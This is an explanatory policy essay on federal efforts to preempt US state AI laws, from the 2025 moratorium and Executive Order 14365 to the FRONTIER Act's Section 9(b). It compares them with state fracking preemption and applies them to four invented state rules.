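In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill whose Section 43201 would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. The section would have covered laws meant to reduce bias, ensure accuracy or promote transparency, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like comparable technology.

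The clause was about as broad as Louisiana's ban on interfering with a permitted well. Hung considers how it would have affected Portland's limits on facial recognition. The city could not have kept enforcing them by describing them as rules about places, because the clause covered any restriction on an AI system. But the clause stopped only enforcement, so the limits would have remained law and become enforceable again after ten years.

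The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, distinguishes ordinary preemption, which replaces state laws with a federal law, from a moratorium, which suspends state authority without requiring a federal standard in the meantime.

Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, compared the moratorium to a 1998 law that barred states from taxing internet access. Congress passed that law for three years, extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016, so states had reason to doubt that the AI moratorium would end after ten years.

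Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version that exempted state laws on subjects such as child safety, but only if they did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* warned that this vague standard would let technology companies challenge nearly any state law. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety worried about its effect on state rules for self-driving cars. Texas cities face a comparable problem under House Bill 40, since a court may need a trial to decide whether a drilling rule is commercially reasonable. Blackburn withdrew her support, and the Senate removed the clause on July 1, 2025.

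### Acting without a statute

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order aims for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "50 discordant State ones", as quoted in Jung's (2026) commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation. It had the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left in a federal broadband program after a state has paid for building networks.

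The order cannot displace state law by itself. Congress created the broadband program in 2021 to extend internet service and attached no condition about AI, so the condition on broadband funding lacks clear support from Congress. A state that loses money could argue that the administration invented the condition. A state that needs the money may still change its law before a court decides.

In its legislative framework of March 20, 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Under the framework, states also could not unduly burden lawful uses of AI or punish developers when other people misuse their models. They could still enforce generally applicable child-protection laws, including against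 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The administration asked Congress to turn the framework into law by the end of the year, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026), but with less than four weeks left Congress has not done so.

On July 1 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement based on the theory that federal law implicitly preempts state measures such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The executive order had asked the agency to explain when a state law that requires developers to alter a model's truthful outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices. Under this argument, a developer would have to deceive its customers if a state required its hiring tool to change accurate scores to make them equal across groups.

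The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC is right that a policy statement cannot preempt state law, since it only explains how an agency interprets a statute. A court could still find that a state law conflicts with the FTC Act, with or without the statement. But the argument for a conflict is also weak, because most rules against discrimination do not require anyone to lie. A developer required to adjust its scores could obey both laws by telling customers about the adjustment.

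### Colorado rewrites its law before a ruling

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care against discrimination and to assess their systems' effects. The executive order singled out the act as a law that might force models to produce false results. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued.

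No court ruled on the 2024 act, which never took effect. Legislators postponed it, and on May 14, 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

Denton, Texas, also repealed its fracking ban before a court could rule on it. But Denton was responding to a new state statute, whereas Colorado faced only lawsuits, and no federal statute expressly displaced its law. The lawsuits may not be the only reason Colorado repealed the law, since Polis had asked for changes when he signed it in 2024 and businesses in the state had lobbied for them since. Because no court ruled on Colorado's law, nobody knows whether the task force can defeat a state AI law when Congress has not acted.

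### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold only the most expensive models reach. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

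New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has similar requirements but a 72-hour reporting deadline. Earlier in 2025 the legislature had passed a stricter version that forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiations with Hochul removed that prohibition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study from a Washington think tank, found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and those that followed what companies already did became law.

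In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the third state frontier AI law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compared all three laws with the House draft.

California has also used preemption, in SB 53, to displace city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The state wants one rule across California for a reason similar to the one its opponents give for a single national rule.

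### From a three-year bar to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have displaced, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on use or deployment. Texas's House Bill 40 drew a similar line between underground and surface activity.

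Preemption based on the line between development and use would have left laws on companion chatbots in force, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* noted. It would have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, part of another California law on marking AI-generated content, and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

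Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. An Institute for Law & AI commentary opposed the draft as written but argued that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

The sponsors moved some way in that direction. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four cosponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after its referral to two House committees that day. The bill would require more of developers than SB 53 does:

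- Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, must publish a risk plan and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they follow it.
- Those that have spent at least $10 billion, and earned more than $5 billion, must also retain a federally licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.
- The Secretary of Commerce may suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

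It also dropped the three-year limit. The preemption clause in the July text has no end date.

### Reading Section 9(b)

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states and cities from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and reports to government about AI incidents. Like New York's drilling law, the clause displaces categories of law, so a state can try to write a rule that falls outside them.

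The word "new" is the most serious drafting problem, because the bill does not define it. California could argue that SB 53 is not new because it predates the federal act. Developers would reply that "new" means additional to the federal duties. The sponsors intended the second meaning, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. But the summary is not part of the bill, and the Supreme Court now relies on the plain wording of express preemption clauses.

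The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* explains that the Supreme Court has given some phrases specific meanings that carry over from one statute to another. Congress could use one of these phrases in an AI statute. For example, the federal law on medical devices displaces state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and the Court has already interpreted those words.

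The bill's definition of a developer includes any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, even for internal use, but its federal duties fall only on developers of frontier models. This difference matters little for disclosures and audits, because the state rules covered there must concern "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines by reference to frontier models. The text on incident reporting has no such limit and covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model".

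Suppose a state required makers of diagnostic software to report errors that injure patients. Section 9(b) could block that rule even though the federal act would not require small software makers to report anything. The heading over that part of the bill, "Frontier AI Incident Reporting", would help the state in court. Adding the word "frontier" to the text would settle the matter.

The three areas may leave out more than the sponsors wanted. Laws protecting whistleblowers probably survive preemption, because they govern what employees may report, not what developers must report. This matters because Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the federal bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

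A state might also forbid the release of dangerous models, as New York's legislature once tried to do. Section 9(b) covers state requirements that developers obtain approval before release, but a flat prohibition is not a disclosure, an audit or a report. Developers would have to argue that it obstructs the Secretary of Commerce's power over dangerous models. The bill makes that power exclusive only against other federal officials, without mentioning the states.

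Four savings clauses let states keep generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, rules on the use of AI, laws protecting minors, and control over their own purchases. Under the clause on use, states may not impose duties on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". Many companies both develop a model and offer it to the public, so courts might have to decide which role a rule on chatbot services regulates.

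The act would also leave a temporary gap, because its preemption would begin when it became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish their plans and commission their first audits. One supporter of the bill, quoted by Capitol Releases, asked Congress to leave state laws in place until the federal replacements are ready.

State attorneys general would receive reports and could sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Lori Trahan's office (2026) said a similar arrangement in the June draft meant the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". The July text weakens that assurance because, for the duties on the largest developers, a suit by the U.S. attorney general would block state suits over the same violations and suspend any already under way. If the federal case ended in a binding settlement on weak terms, the states might have nothing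 left to pursue.

### A federal floor and who would apply it

On November 19 Trahan released a plan to turn Section 9(b) into "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal act would survive. She has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the act in a House that Democrats will control.

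Someone would have to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one, which can be hard. For example, a federal rule might require any loss of control over a model to be reported within 15 days, while a state rule might require a report within 24 hours, but only when someone has been hurt. The state rule is faster but covers fewer incidents, so a judge who compared the laws as a whole could go either way. A judge who compared them duty by duty would let the state require faster reports of injuries and would keep the federal duty for everything else.

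A stricter rule can also protect people less. The FRONTIER Act lets developers black out parts of a published audit to protect cybersecurity or public safety. A state that required them to publish the full audit could help an attacker find a weakness.

Congress has handled the problem in several ways. Financial privacy law preserves state laws that give consumers greater protection, and a federal agency decides which ones qualify. The Center for American Progress recommends the Clean Air Act as a model, but that act treats factories and cars differently. States may generally set stricter limits for factories without federal permission, while California needs a federal waiver for its car standards, and successive administrations have granted and revoked waivers. States that distrust the current administration would want the rule for factories.

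SB 53 lets California itself decide whether a federal reporting rule can replace the state's. If the state's emergency services office designates the federal rule as at least substantially equivalent, a developer may follow that rule instead.

Congress could avoid most of the comparison by preempting a state law only if it excuses a developer from a federal duty or makes compliance with that duty impossible. Courts already know how to apply that test. Colorado's 2019 drilling law comes close by allowing local rules "more protective or stricter" than the state's, though it also requires them to be reasonable. Such a clause would give developers little uniformity, and the organizers of a December panel asked whether a federal floor would leave developers with the current patchwork.

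The Senate is discussing a different bargain. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

### Four invented state rules

To compare the federal measures, suppose a state adopts these four rules and enforces them with civil fines:

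1. AI developers must tell the attorney general within 72 hours if someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works.
2. Employers may use only hiring software that has passed a bias audit in the past year.
3. Chatbot services may not hold sexual conversations with minors.
4. State agencies may buy only AI systems that pass a security test.

No court has decided any of these questions, so the results are inferences from the texts. The floor column assumes that Trahan's rewrite keeps the same three areas and savings clauses.

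| State rule | 2025 moratorium | Section 9(b) as introduced | Federal floor | FTC's conflict theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Blocked | Blocked | Stands if more protective than the federal duty | Probably stands |
| Hiring audits | Blocked | Stands | Stands | Most exposed |
| Protection of minors | Blocked | Stands | Stands | Probably stands |
| State purchasing | Uncertain | Stands | Stands | Probably stands |

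The moratorium would have blocked even the rule on minors, because that rule singled out AI. A general law against sexual communication with children that covered chatbots along with everyone else would have survived. The state could have defended its purchasing rules by arguing that a customer choosing products is not regulating them, but the clause did not clearly protect purchasing rules that made AI harder to sell.

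Section 9(b) does not preempt hiring audits because they test for bias, which is unrelated to catastrophic risk. A software company might argue that the savings clause on use forbids duties on developers about "evaluation". The state would answer that a law outside the three areas does not need a savings clause.

Under the FTC's theory, the audit rule would be vulnerable to preemption if software could pass only by altering accurate results. The state could reduce that risk by requiring employers to publish the audit and letting applicants and regulators judge it. The other three rules do not require a model to produce false output, and a chatbot's refusal to hold a conversation is not deceptive.

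### One standard or several

The case for a single standard is stronger for AI models than it was for gas wells, because companies build each model for a national market. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, the damage may fall in a state whose legislature never considered the risk. Obernolte and Trahan made this point in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government), and added that a bipartisan law is more likely to survive changes of government.

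Libertarian and free-market groups go further. In 2024, Adam Thierer of R Street, the think tank that defended Texas's override of city drilling rules, proposed a "learning period" during which governments would hold off on new AI rules. Scholars at the Cato Institute have argued that a patchwork of state laws hurts small companies most, since large ones can afford lawyers in every state. That is a good argument against fifty different laws on hiring software, but it has little bearing on frontier AI laws, which exempt small companies from their main duties.

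The evidence on cost is limited, as it was for drilling. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the association's assumptions about growth. The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131.

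Audit fees alone probably do not justify a ceiling, based on a rough calculation. If three states each required a separate $5 million audit every year on top of the federal one, a developer would pay an extra $45 million over three years. That is 4.5 percent of the minimum AI spending that makes a developer "large" under the FRONTIER Act and less than half a percent of the minimum for a "very large" one. Contradictory rules would be a stronger reason for a ceiling, for example if one state required developers to publish test results that another ordered them to keep secret. Of the three areas, incident reporting has the weakest case for displacing state rules because duplicate reports cost so little.

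Defenders of state authority argue mainly from experience with Congress. Carson said that state lawmakers had protected families for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI proposed that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". For frontier developers, the FRONTIER Act nearly meets that test, because it adds audits and emergency powers that California lacks. It fails the test for the smaller developers whose incident reports it might block, and during the months before the duties it imposes take effect.

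The fracking record supports part of each side's case. Texas shows that a higher government can override local rules without lasting conflict if it leaves localities in charge of the matters residents notice most, which for AI are probably children, jobs and schools. Colorado shows that a ceiling on local rules can fail politically when people do not trust the higher government to protect them, and that the floor that replaced it leaves some disputes unresolved. Neither state had to plan for a single accident that could harm people across the country, so the drilling cases offer little help in judging how uniform the rules for the most dangerous models need to be.
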